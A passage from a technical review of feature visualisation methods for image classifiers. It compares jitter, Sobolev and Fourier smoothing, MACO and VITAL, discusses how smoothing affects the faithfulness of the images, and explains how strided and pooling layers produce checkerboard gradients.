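3. It rescaled the image by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. It rotated the image by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. It shifted the image again, by up to 8 pixels, and cropped off the padding.

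The authors thought the new coordinates gave much better images, and sooner. They judged this by eye and warned that the many settings made a fair comparison hard.

### Jitter changes the objective

Jitter means shifting the image by a random amount before each step. It looks like a minor detail, but it changes what the search maximises. Without jitter, the target is the response $a(x)$. With a random transformation $\tau$, the target becomes the average

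$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\,[a(\tau(x))].$$

A preconditioner only changes the route to the stationary points of $a$, whereas jitter gives the search a different set of stationary points.

For a unit that outputs a sum of pixels with weights $w$, averaging over shifts is equivalent to blurring $w$. If every shift from −16 to 16 pixels is equally likely, the finest wave keeps only 1/33 of its weight, about 3%. So jitter can produce a smooth image without a preconditioner.

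In a convolutional network, the effect is more selective, because shifting the image mostly shifts a channel's responses and leaves their total unchanged. The main exceptions are at the borders and in layers that skip positions, where the response depends on how a pattern lines up with the grid. Jitter removes the reward for patterns that work at only one alignment, and *Feature Visualization* lists these layers as a suspected cause of much of the high-frequency pattern. Rotation and scaling suppress fine detail more strongly. Rotating an image by one degree moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels, which is most of a full cycle of the finest wave.

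*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) measured the combined effect of such transformations. It used Fourier coordinates to visualise the classes of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The search reached an average class score of 12.4 without transformations and 3.22 with them. Both cases used the same coordinates, so the transformations alone lowered the score by about three quarters.

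This makes it hard to attribute the appearance of most published images to the preconditioner. According to *Feature Visualization*, Øygard and Mordvintsev both used jitter along with their treatment of the gradient, and most images in the article use the full list of transformations. The clearest evidence for the preconditioner is still the trial mentioned in the previous section, which used no other regularisation.

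The same problem affects *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, in which Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 steps of gradient ascent in Fourier coordinates on three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer. The images for "ladybug" show red and black spots for all four networks, though the transformer's are more diffuse. The paper attributes the reduction in noise to the Fourier coordinates. But the algorithm as printed uses plain ascent and gives the Fourier waves no scale factors, so switching from pixels to waves changes nothing except perhaps the step length. Unless the code includes scale factors that the paper leaves out, the reduction in noise comes from jittering, scaling and rotating the image.

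### Blurring the update or blurring the image

Baust and colleagues compared the two kinds of blurring directly. They took their framework from medical image registration, the task of aligning two scans. With a smoothing filter $K$, the two schemes are

$$\text{update smoothing: } x \leftarrow x + \eta K g, \qquad \text{image smoothing: } x \leftarrow K(x + \eta g).$$

They also tested a combined scheme that smooths the update and then smooths the whole image.

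Update smoothing is the preconditioned step of the previous section, so an invertible filter leaves its stationary points alone. Image smoothing stops somewhere else. Suppose the filter multiplies a certain wave by $s$. If that wave has amplitude $u$ in the image and $g_u$ in the gradient, the search stops when $u = s(u + \eta g_u)$, or

$$g_u = \frac{1-s}{s\,\eta}\,u.$$

The gradient at this point is nonzero and exactly balances what the next blur removes, just as it would balance a penalty on that wave. In the two-frequency example, with factors of 1/2 and 1/100 and a step size of 1, image smoothing stops at (0.5, 0.04), the same point as with the explicit roughness penalty in the previous section. Update smoothing with the same filter eventually reaches (1, 4).

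The formula also contains the step size $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ instead of 1, image smoothing stops at about (0.09, 0.004), because each step uphill is much smaller but the image is blurred just as much. The step size therefore changes the final image, not only how fast the method reaches it.

Image smoothing also treats old and new detail differently. The latest update has passed through the filter once, while an update from 100 steps ago has passed through it 100 times and contributes only broad shapes. With Gaussian filters, the width of the accumulated blur grows with the square root of the number of steps. (Baust and colleagues write it as growing in direct proportion, but it is the squares of the widths that add.)

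The first test used the class "king crab" and VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional classifier. Each image took 160 steps with a step size of 5 and a filter of 11 by 11 pixels. Update smoothing gave only fine detail. Image smoothing and the combined scheme gave both coarse and fine structure, and their images included people holding the crab, as people often do in the training photographs. In every scheme, the Sobolev filter gave crisper images than the Gaussian.

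The filters were weak, which helps explain why smoothing the updates gave only fine detail. The authors chose each filter's strength so that its values fell to about 0.0001 near the edge of the window. By a rough calculation, the Sobolev filter then leaves the finest horizontal and vertical waves with between a third and a half of their strength, while the matching Gaussian leaves less than 1%. At a third of full strength, 160 steps move the finest wave about as far as 50 unsmoothed steps would. The experiment therefore shows little about what strong Sobolev smoothing of the updates would do, and the Sobolev images are crisp partly because the filter removed so little.

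The test on "daisy" covered VGG19 and two deeper networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. It used Sobolev filters of 9 by 9 pixels and also compared the smoothing methods with total variation, a common penalty that adds up the steepness of the image at every point. On all three networks, image smoothing and the combined scheme gave a wider range of scales than update smoothing or total variation. The images from ResNet50 and DenseNet121 were slightly less crisp and natural than those from VGG19.

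The king crab images still used two pixels of jitter. The daisy images were made both with and without jittering and enlarging the image during the run, and these additions did not significantly improve them. Smoothing can therefore produce coarse structure without jitter, though the successful schemes here also changed the objective. The comparison between networks is less reliable because the initial step size was 60 for ResNet50 and 5 for the other two, and in image smoothing the step size helps set the effective penalty.

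### The transfer test

Baust and colleagues also made a quantitative comparison, using feature inversion instead of activation maximisation. Feature inversion starts with a photograph, records the activity it causes in one layer, and searches for a new image that causes the same activity. They reconstructed 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and gave the reconstructions to a different network to classify. If that network named the right class, the reconstruction had kept the important information.

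| Method | VGG19 to DenseNet121, top-1 | top-5 | DenseNet121 to VGG19, top-1 | top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 65.7% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Update smoothing | 43.5% | 67.3% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Combined smoothing | 13.8% | 30.6% | 10.4% | 21.6% |

(Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores.)

The combined scheme gave the smoothest images. For reconstructions from VGG19, it lost most of the information that DenseNet121 needed, but for reconstructions from DenseNet121, its accuracy was more than double that of update smoothing. With 1,000 images, both differences are too large to be chance. DenseNet121 is the deeper network and its gradients probably contain more noise, so heavy smoothing removes more noise than signal from them but more signal than noise from VGG19's. No single amount of smoothing was best for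 both networks, and the most natural-looking images did not always carry the most information.

This does not show which method gives the best feature visualisations, because activation maximisation has no correct image to compare the results with, unlike inversion, which tries to recover a known photograph.

### MACO: a constraint instead of a metric

Fel and colleagues found that delaying high frequencies with a preconditioner was not enough on deep networks. They used Fourier coordinates to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, then compared the average strength of each frequency with the average over ImageNet. The synthetic images had far more energy at high frequencies, which the team had not seen on older networks such as VGG.

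Their method, magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO), separates each wave into a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. It sets every magnitude to the ImageNet average and optimises only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right), \qquad r = \text{average of } |\mathcal{F}(x')| \text{ over ImageNet images } x'.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\varphi$ the list of phases. The authors chose this split because people recognise objects mainly from phase, which determines where edges fall. They ran 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam. The only transformations were random noise and crops that covered about a quarter of the image on average. An optional transparency mask then faded out the areas that received little gradient during the run.

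Under MACO, the balance of frequencies in the image contains no information about the network. In the linear example $a + 4b$, plain ascent gives $b/a = 4$. If photographs have an average ratio of 0.1, MACO gives 0.1 for any network. Only the arrangement of the waves can depend on the network.

The MACO paper compares the method with Fourier coordinates and with optimisation in pixel space on FlexiViT, another vision transformer (ViT) and ResNetV2, using 500 images per method and network. Its plausibility score is the distance between a synthetic image and ImageNet photographs of the same class, measured in the network's intermediate layers, so lower is better. MACO scored between 1,097 and 1,473 and Fourier coordinates between 1,815 and 1,837. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the feature statistics of a whole set of synthetic images with those of real ones, and lower is again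 better. MACO's lead on FID was small, with scores of 231 against 250 on FlexiViT, 242 against 258 on ViT and 313 against 318 on ResNetV2. In a transfer test, six other classifiers assigned the intended class to MACO images 48% to 97% of the time, against 20% to 64% for the Fourier images.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of fixing the magnitudes, because the Fourier images used ten transformations and MACO used two. A separate test on FlexiViT, which removed MACO's parts one after another, comes closer to isolating it.

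| Method on FlexiViT | Class score | Plausibility distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 572 | 211 |
| MACO without mask, crops or noise | 11.7 | 707 | 325 |
| Fourier with transformations | 3.22 | 673 | 259 |
| Fourier without transformations | 12.4 | 736 | 313 |

Without masks or transformations, MACO is slightly better than Fourier coordinates on plausibility and slightly worse on FID. Most of MACO's improvement comes from random crops, which reduce its FID by 91 points. Fixing the magnitudes may make crops work better, but it has little effect on these scores by itself.

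The human results are stronger. In an online study, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate a class unit more. Some saw MACO images first, some saw Fourier images, and a control group saw none. MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the transparency mask and 2.5 without it, relative to the control group. Fourier images gave no significant benefit. The task tests prediction, as faithfulness requires. However, every unit represented a named class such as "broccoli" or "cowboy boot", and no group saw only the name. Participants may have recognised the object in the MACO image and chosen the copy that left it visible, and they could have done this just as well given only the word "broccoli".

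### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) compares pixel, Fourier and MACO coordinates in a different setting. Its method starts from a photograph $x_0$ and changes it to increase a unit's response while keeping its features $f_\ell$ in some layer close to the original ones:

$$\max_x\; a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\|.$$

On InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), pixel coordinates added adversarial noise. Fourier and MACO coordinates both made visible, meaningful changes, but MACO's were slightly noisier and had less contrast. MACO used the starting photograph's magnitudes here, and the authors judged it "over-constrained" and chose Fourier coordinates. They compared the images by eye, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests the strictest constraint is not always the best, especially on an older network where high frequencies cause less trouble.

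The paper measures distance in an early layer instead of in pixels because images that look different can be close in pixel distance. For example, an image striped with two shades of grey, at brightness 0.4 and 0.5, is closer in pixel distance to a plain image of either shade (0.07 per pixel) than the two plain images are to each other (0.1). But a person would see the striped image as the odd one out, and it is also the farthest from the others in the network's early layers. With a pixel penalty, the search therefore spread faint patterns across the background, while a penalty in an early layer kept the changes near the relevant objects. The early-layer distance comes from the network under study, unlike a distance built from ImageNet statistics.

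Several checks support the method. When the authors replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, the changes moved towards seemingly random targets and then disappeared. Across 50 classes, accentuated images produced activity inside the network that correlated better with the activity from photographs of the same class than the photographs' activity correlated with each other. People were also asked to predict which of two photographs activates a unit. Their average accuracy was 58.4% with accentuated images, 55.9% with the photograph that activated the unit most, and 50.3% with no help. The authors report p = 0.021 for the comparison, but the standard errors were about 5 points, so the advantage over photographs is small at best.

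The method can show what would raise the score rather than what the network detected in the photograph, a weakness that is hidden when optimisation starts from noise. Accentuating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana produced school-bus features, although the iguana strongly inhibited that class. The paper recommends a mask that hides changes in regions that did not contribute to the original response.

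### VITAL: matching the features of real images

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, starts with a set of real reference images and looks for a synthetic image whose features have the same distribution. This matching replaces maximisation as the main goal. For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs with that label. For a unit inside the network, they are small patches of photographs that activate the unit strongly.

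In each channel of the chosen layers, the program sorts the activations of every reference image by size and averages the sorted lists. The largest average becomes the target for the position where the synthetic image is most active, the next largest becomes the target for the next most active position, and so on. For example, if a channel of the synthetic image has activations (3, 9, 1) and the averaged reference list is (0, 2, 5), the targets are (2, 5, 0) and the loss is the mean squared difference, 6. The search changes the pixels to reduce the sum of this loss over all channels and chosen layers. An image that repeats the same dog face everywhere has too many high activations, so its loss is high.

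For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. This stops grass from appearing merely because the animals that strongly activate the unit stand on it. Class images normally omit this step, so the loss includes neither the class score nor any other measure of what the network uses to recognise the class. The search instead matches the image's features in the network to those of photographs with the class label.

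The image for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed a whole mushroom without relevance weights, but only the cap and the colour of the spores when the weights were added. The paper describes this as a trade-off between how easily people can interpret the image and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning.

The evaluation for ResNet50 measured how often the network assigned an image to its intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did the same. It also included the FID.

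| Images | ResNet50 accuracy | CLIP top-1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |

DeepInversion is an older method that maximises a class score while also matching feature statistics. The Fourier row used MACO's noise and crops instead of the transformations in *Feature Visualization*, so it does not test that paper's 2017 method.

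MACO's low accuracy is hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, whose MACO images from ResNetV2 were classified correctly by six other classifiers at least 82% of the time. The networks, image sizes and implementations differed. MACO's crops may matter too, since optimising mostly on a quarter of the image at a time can fill the whole image with several competing objects. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither set of numbers reliably measures how well MACO works.

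Görgün and colleagues also ran two human studies. In the first, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name or a set of reference patches, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best on every task, and its median similarity to the correct class name was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. These tasks measure whether people can recognise the intended subject. In the second study, 42 participants predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph, much as in the MACO study. For classes, 100% of answers were correct with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with Fourier images. If each participant answered once per method, VITAL's lead over MACO is three answers. For units inside the network, the figures were 95.2% for VITAL, 88.9% for MACO and 87.3% for Fourier images.

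The paper does not mention a control group that saw no visualisations in the second study. In a pilot for the MACO study, people who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time because the squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues then made the task harder. If the VITAL study had similarly easy pairs, most of its correct answers would not have depended on the visualisations.

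### What plausibility and FID reward

A method that ignored the network and returned random photographs of the target class would do very well on plausibility. A large set of these photographs would have an FID close to zero, and CLIP would recognise them about as often as it recognises any photographs. Images can therefore score well on these metrics without containing information about the network, so good scores cannot establish faithfulness.

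The scores also favour methods that impose the property being measured. MACO gives its images the frequency balance of ImageNet. VITAL directly matches the features of ImageNet photographs, and Görgün and colleagues note that FID is aligned with this objective. Fel and colleagues concede more generally that a visualisation that exposes a spurious feature may have to depart from the statistics of natural images, and would then score worse on their measures. For example, if a network relies on a strange high-frequency texture, a good explanation of it should look unnatural.

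FID also depends on which network supplies the features. Görgün and colleagues found that with ResNet50 features, MACO scored better than Fourier coordinates on ConvNeXt (370 against 454) and ViT-L-32 (281 against 332). With features from the network under study, Fourier coordinates scored better on both (59.6 against 62.6, and 1,983 against 2,319).

The same paper directly tests how much of the image comes from the prior by keeping ResNet50 fixed and adding photographs of other classes to VITAL's references. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images fell from 66.6% to 47.3% and the FID rose from 59 to 113. The images changed substantially even though the network stayed the same. ResNet50's own accuracy on them stayed at 99.9%, so that score could not be used to detect the contamination.

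One of the paper's measures does use the unit's response. It is how often a unit responded more strongly to a synthetic image than to one of the 50 photographs that activated it most. Across 90 units inside ResNet50, VITAL scored 56%, Fourier coordinates 31% and MACO 26%. VITAL is clearly ahead, but the photographs would score 50% against themselves, so on this measure VITAL is only slightly better than the photographs.

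## Three views of what a smoothed image shows

Researchers hold three views of what a smoothed image shows. On the first, smoothing is a better way to search for the same maximum, so the image shows what the unit responds to. On the second, smoothing is a prior, an assumption about images that ends up in the picture. On the third, the choice of metric hardly matters, because one extreme image reveals little about a unit's ordinary behaviour, whichever method made it. These views don't divide researchers into rival schools, and *Feature Visualization* contains support for all three.

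### Smoothing as better optimisation

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared the steepest directions under L2, under L∞ and in decorrelated coordinates. The three look very different, but all are valid directions for the same objective. On this view, a smoothed gradient is as valid as a raw one.

The raw gradient is not neutral either. The pixel metric takes no account of where pixels are because of how computers store images, and nothing the network has learned gives a reason to prefer such a metric. Anyone who objects that a Sobolev metric favours smooth images has to explain why the standard should be a metric that takes no account of smoothness. Plain descent also progresses slowly, which suggests that the noisy image may come from an unfinished search.

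The obvious reply to this argument is that if no metric is privileged, no image that depends on the choice of metric is privileged either. The optimisation view holds only if the different searches end at the same image, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not establish.

The particular metric they chose is also better justified for training a model than for feature visualisation. They recommend coordinates in which the data are "decorrelated and whitened", meaning that the components vary independently and by equal amounts. In linear regression, the covariance of the inputs determines the curvature of the squared-error loss with respect to the weights, so whitening the inputs makes the loss equally curved in every direction and plain descent fast. In feature visualisation, the weights are fixed and the image varies. The relevant curvature is that of the response $a(x)$, which depends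 on the network and need not match the statistics of photographs. In the two-frequency example, the response was equally curved in both directions, so plain ascent needed only one step, while smoothed ascent needed hundreds.

A better optimiser should also reach a higher response in the same number of steps, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged the improvement by eye.

### Curve detectors, the best-tested case

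*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) offers a stronger defence of smoothed images by checking them thoroughly. It examines ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 whose visualisations show curved lines at different angles. The images showed curves every time, even when the objective included a term that rewarded differences between them. The team still doubted that this was enough, because a neuron might behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activation, or respond weakly to a second kind of pattern that never appears in images optimised to activate it strongly.

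They therefore looked at how one of the neurons responded to ImageNet images across its whole range of activation. It fired in 11% of cases. The images that activated it most had curves like the one in the visualisation, and curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned activated it less. Straight lines left it close to firing, and curves more than 45 degrees off its preferred angle inhibited it most.

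Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The labels matched the activation levels well, but strong activations were too rare to see on a plot of all the responses. When the team weighted each image by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they found subtle curves in many of the images Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. They found those curves by applying feature visualisation to the neuron's inputs, so this last check is not fully independent.

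Synthetic images gave cleaner evidence. The team drew them without following a gradient, so the choice of metric cannot explain why the neuron responds to them. The team varied the orientation and curvature of the drawn curves. The curves that activated the neuron most, up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in the visualisation. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the team rounded the angles into arcs.

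The weights support this account. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found strong positive weights from an earlier curve detector to a later one, arranged along the curve. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by largely the same team, set a network's weights by hand, and the resulting curve neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the learned ones do.

In this case, the main content of the smoothed image is real, but the image is incomplete because it does not show how fragile the unit's response is. The tests with drawn curves also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues expected worse weaknesses among the far larger number of possible changes to the pixels. The work took months instead of the week they had planned, so nobody is likely to check every unit in a network this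 way.

*Zoom In* makes the broader claim that visualisation establishes a causal link, because "everything in the resulting image was added to cause the neuron to fire more". With a smoothed gradient, this is not true of every pixel. In the two-pixel image with derivatives 5 and −3, suppose the blur gives each pixel 60% of its own derivative and 40% of its neighbour's. The step becomes (1.8, 0.2), so the second pixel gets brighter even though brightening it lowers the response. The whole step still raises the response, by $5 \times 1.8 - 3 \times 0.2 = 8.4$ per unit of step length. The claim does hold for each wave separately, since the uniform and alternating parts of the step both raise the response. But a viewer cannot assume that brightening a particular spot raised the response just because that spot is bright in a smoothed image.

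### Smoothing as a prior

Many users of these methods describe them as regularisation, and Baust and colleagues present the Sobolev gradient this way. *SALVE* describes random transformations of the image as "implicit regularizers" against high-frequency artefacts, and *Probing the Probes* describes them as regularising towards natural image statistics. *Feature Visualization* recommends imposing a more natural structure through "some kind of prior, regularizer, or constraint". Unlike preconditioners, transformations change the objective, so these descriptions don't establish what a preconditioner does.

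For a simple unit, one can calculate the prior exactly. Let the response be $a(x) = w \cdot x$, and suppose that photographs, measured from their average, follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $C$. Real photographs do not, but their covariance is all that the Fourier coordinates use. Someone who wants an image that is both plausible as a photograph and strongly activating could maximise

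$$\beta\, w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top C^{-1} x,$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of the response. The solution is $x = \beta C w$. Now run plain ascent from the average photograph, with no penalty, in coordinates where $AA^\top = C$. Each step adds $\eta C w$, so after $n$ steps the image is $n\eta C w$. The two images are identical when $\beta = n\eta$. The search without a prior returns exactly what the search with a prior would have returned, and more steps only increase the contrast.

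Researchers then choose between methods by looking at the results, as Yosinski and colleagues did with their settings. They could keep a filter that produced clear pictures of things the unit does not detect, and would reject one that produced accurate but unreadable pictures.

The noise that smoothing removes may also matter. A readable image cannot show whether the network uses patterns too fine for people to notice. Even if the noise is an artefact of layers that skip positions or pool their inputs, as is usually argued, those layers are part of the network, and the network may still use the noise. Removing it is more worrying because it resembles adversarial examples, whose small patterns do change the network's outputs for photographs. A method that removes the noise to make an image readable partly assumes an answer to the question it was meant to investigate.

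*Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, an essay by John Wentworth, gives a more general reason to worry about the choice of metric. Wentworth asks what an interpretation could rely on if it had to stay the same whatever coordinates one used to describe each layer's activity. One can apply any smooth, reversible change of coordinates to a layer and undo it before the next without changing the function the network computes. Near any one point, only the rank of the map between layers stays the same under all such changes. The rank is the number of independent directions the map preserves. Over larger regions, the topology of the level sets also stays the same. A level set contains all the inputs that give the same output, and its topology includes whether it forms a line or a loop.

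Wentworth wrote about internal layers, but the same test applies to images. A unit's response to a given image passes, because describing the image in other coordinates does not change the response. The set of images with the highest possible response also passes. The steepest direction fails, and so does any image that depends on it, such as one from a search that stopped early or settled at one of several maxima. A maximum under a size limit also fails if the limit changes with the metric.

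Wentworth acknowledges that complete coordinate freedom is too strict, and he looks for a legitimate source of preferred coordinates. One option is the data, because an arbitrary change of coordinates would lose facts such as which pixels are neighbours. He has reservations about this because it imports human knowledge, when one would prefer to use only what the network has learned. The same reservation applies to a Sobolev metric. A commenter on the essay replied that convolutional layers already depend on pixel positions, because they cannot mix pixels from distant parts of the picture. The network's own structure therefore gives some support to a metric based on neighbouring pixels, but it does not determine the value of $\gamma$ or justify using the covariance of photographs.

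### What a fixed filter can add

Fel and colleagues distinguish sharply between simple regularisation and learned priors. They object to generative models, networks trained to produce realistic images, because nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's. They call frequency penalties and random transformations faithful because "they only depend on the model under study".

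Taken literally, this is wrong, because researchers choose the strength of a penalty and the range of rotations, and the magnitudes in MACO come from ImageNet. Fel and colleagues also describe their aim as using minimal priors to get the least biased visualisations, which is easier to defend.

A filter contains very little information. A generator trained on photographs can draw a dog whether or not the unit detects dogs, but a Gaussian blur, which has only one adjustable number, cannot. The filter is also the same for every unit, so if the image shows a dog for one unit and a daisy for another, the difference must come from the network.

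*Probing the Probes* makes a comparison of this kind. It visualises concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activity that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse". The authors found these directions in two ways, one of which used image segmentation. The images for the segmentation-based directions showed boats with less water and horses with less grass or hay than the others did. The authors judged this by eye, but they used the same visualisation method for both sets, so a fixed prior is unlikely to explain the difference.

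The prior can still affect which of the network's preferences appear. If a unit responds to both the shape of a dog's ears and the texture of its fur, a low-pass filter brings out the ears first. The ears are then prominent partly because of the filter, even though the network does respond to them. Differences between images made with the same filter are therefore better evidence about the network than the overall look of any one image.

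### One extreme input

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reject an assumption behind the debate so far, that finding the strongest input would explain the unit. Even a perfect search returns only the point where the response is highest, and knowing where a function is highest tells us very little about its values elsewhere.

Suppose two units reach their maximum response of 100 for the same synthetic dog face. On photographs, one responds at 10 to dogs and 0 to everything else, while the other responds at 10 to dogs and 9 to lorries. A perfect search returns the same image for both units under any metric. Geirhos and colleagues prove general results of this kind and conclude that no method based on maximally activating images can be guaranteed to describe a network when little else is known about it.

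Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already described a milder form of the problem in *Feature Visualization*. Their simple visualisation of one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they generated a varied set of images, some had no eyes, and photographs confirmed that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. One photograph showed a spoon of similar texture and colour. The first image showed something the neuron responds to but gave the wrong impression of its range.

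One response is to replace the single image with a distribution of images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with the distribution $p$ of natural images and look for the closest distribution with a given average response. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The solution is

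$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)},$$

which gives natural images more weight the more strongly they activate the unit. Zhou and colleagues criticise activation maximisation for artefacts of regularisation and for "typical set mismatch", the problem that the most probable point in a high-dimensional distribution can look nothing like a typical sample.

The Gaussian example shows how large this mismatch can be. There, the smoothed visualisation $\beta C w$ is the centre of $q$, and samples from $q$ vary around it as much as photographs vary around their average. If each of 154,587 whitened coordinates varies by about 1, a typical sample is about 393 units from the centre, and almost none are close to it. The smoothed visualisation is then like an average of many faces, which may be informative about the group even though no member looks like it.

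This solution brings back the problem of the prior, because it requires a choice of $p$. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into realistic images. This is the kind of learned prior that Fel and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The best reply to Geirhos and colleagues is that trained units are not arbitrary functions. The curve detector's response, for example, fell gradually as curves became less like the one in its visualisation. Their proof covers every possible function, so it rules out a guarantee that the images are reliable, but it does not show how often they mislead in practice. Geirhos and colleagues consider visualisations useful for exploring but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining them with dataset examples. The metric can still matter under their argument, because published images are rarely perfect maxima. A metric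 that keeps the search closer to photographs may produce an image more relevant to the unit's ordinary behaviour.

### Evidence that would separate the views

Some units clearly use high frequencies. *Zoom In* describes high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine patterns on one side and smooth ones on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports tests with synthetic patterns that varied in orientation and in the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations. A strong enough filter would remove the fine patterns, half of what such a unit detects, from its visualisation. But people can see these patterns and understand their purpose, which is not true of the static that plain ascent produces. If the network also relies on that static, smoothing hides part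 of what the network uses, however much it helps the search.

Researchers can also gather evidence by altering the weights or the metric and seeing how the image changes. If smoothing only speeds up the search, replacing the trained weights with random ones should transform the image, while changing the metric should make no difference after enough steps. If smoothing acts as a prior, changing the metric should alter even the finished image, and some of the image's character should remain when the weights are random. This comparison cannot answer Geirhos and colleagues, because an image can depend heavily on the trained weights and still be a poor guide to the unit's ordinary behaviour.

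Their objection depends on whether the image helps people predict the model's responses to photographs. If images made with two metrics look different but help people predict equally well, the choice of metric is secondary. In the human study by Fel and colleagues, MACO did better than Fourier coordinates, which suggests that the choice does matter, although the different transformations may account for some of the advantage.

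## Is the high-frequency part of the gradient an artefact or real behaviour?

Much of the high-frequency pattern in a pixel gradient comes from the layers where a convolutional classifier shrinks its grid, so many researchers call it an artefact and filter it out. But the gradient correctly describes how the output responds to small changes in the pixels, and some patterns too faint for people to see help networks classify ordinary photographs.

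### How downsampling leaves a checkerboard

In *Feature Visualization*, the suspected sources of the high-frequency part of the gradient are strided convolutions, which move their filter more than one pixel at a time, and pooling layers, which replace each small window with a single number.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a minimal example. A filter of 2 by 2 pixels has the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and it moves two pixels at a time. Each window of the image then gives one output, $x_{11} + x_{12} + x_{21} - x_{22}$. The windows do not overlap, so each pixel meets only one of the four weights, and that weight is its gradient. For a 4 by 4 image, the gradient of the summed outputs is

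$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights. The gradient at each of these pixels would be $1+1+1-1 = 2$, so there would be no pattern. With the stride of two, only a quarter of the gradient's energy is in its uniform part. The rest alternates from one pixel to the next horizontally, vertically, or both.

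Overlapping windows do not solve the problem. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has nine weights of 1 and a stride of two. Some pixels then fall in four windows, some in two and some in only one, so the gradient repeats the tile

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2\\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

even though the filter itself is perfectly smooth.

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each window. In a window containing 3, 7, 2 and 5, a slight change to the 3 has no effect on the output, so the backward pass gives the whole gradient to the position of the 7 and zero to the other three. Average pooling would give each position a quarter. The position of the largest value varies from window to window, so max-pooling produces scattered spikes in the gradient rather than a regular grid.

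In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced the gradient back through the layers of ResNet50 and found that its share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced the high frequencies. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same jumps, so the pattern can appear without any learning. Yosinski and colleagues' explanation, that learned weights amplify high frequencies, can therefore explain at most part of the effect.

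The gradient is still correct. In the 4 by 4 example, adding 0.1 to the brightness of a pixel marked −1 lowers the summed output by 0.1.

### Removing the pattern inside the network

Herdt and colleagues tested removing the pattern at its source. Their simplest method changes only the backward pass. At each strided convolution except the first, it shifts the gradient by zero or one pixel along each axis and averages the four copies. In the example above, this gives 0.5 everywhere. They computed saliency maps at hidden layers and found them much smoother, but warned that it was no longer clear whether the maps explained the original model.

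They therefore made the same change to the forward pass, so that the smooth gradient became the true gradient of a slightly different network. Averaging over the four shifts is equivalent to blurring the input to each strided layer with a 2 by 2 window. They also trained a surrogate that replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth resizing step between them. They fitted these to reproduce the original layer's output. The table gives each version's ImageNet accuracy.

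| Network | Original | Surrogate | Blurred forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29% | 73.12% | 53.25% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 76.05% | 73.00% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 57.89% | 57.86% | 56.10% |

Blurring lowered ResNet34's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so its predictions depend on detail that the blur weakens. The drop probably overstates this dependence, because nobody retrained the later layers to work with blurred inputs. ResNet50's accuracy fell by only about three points.

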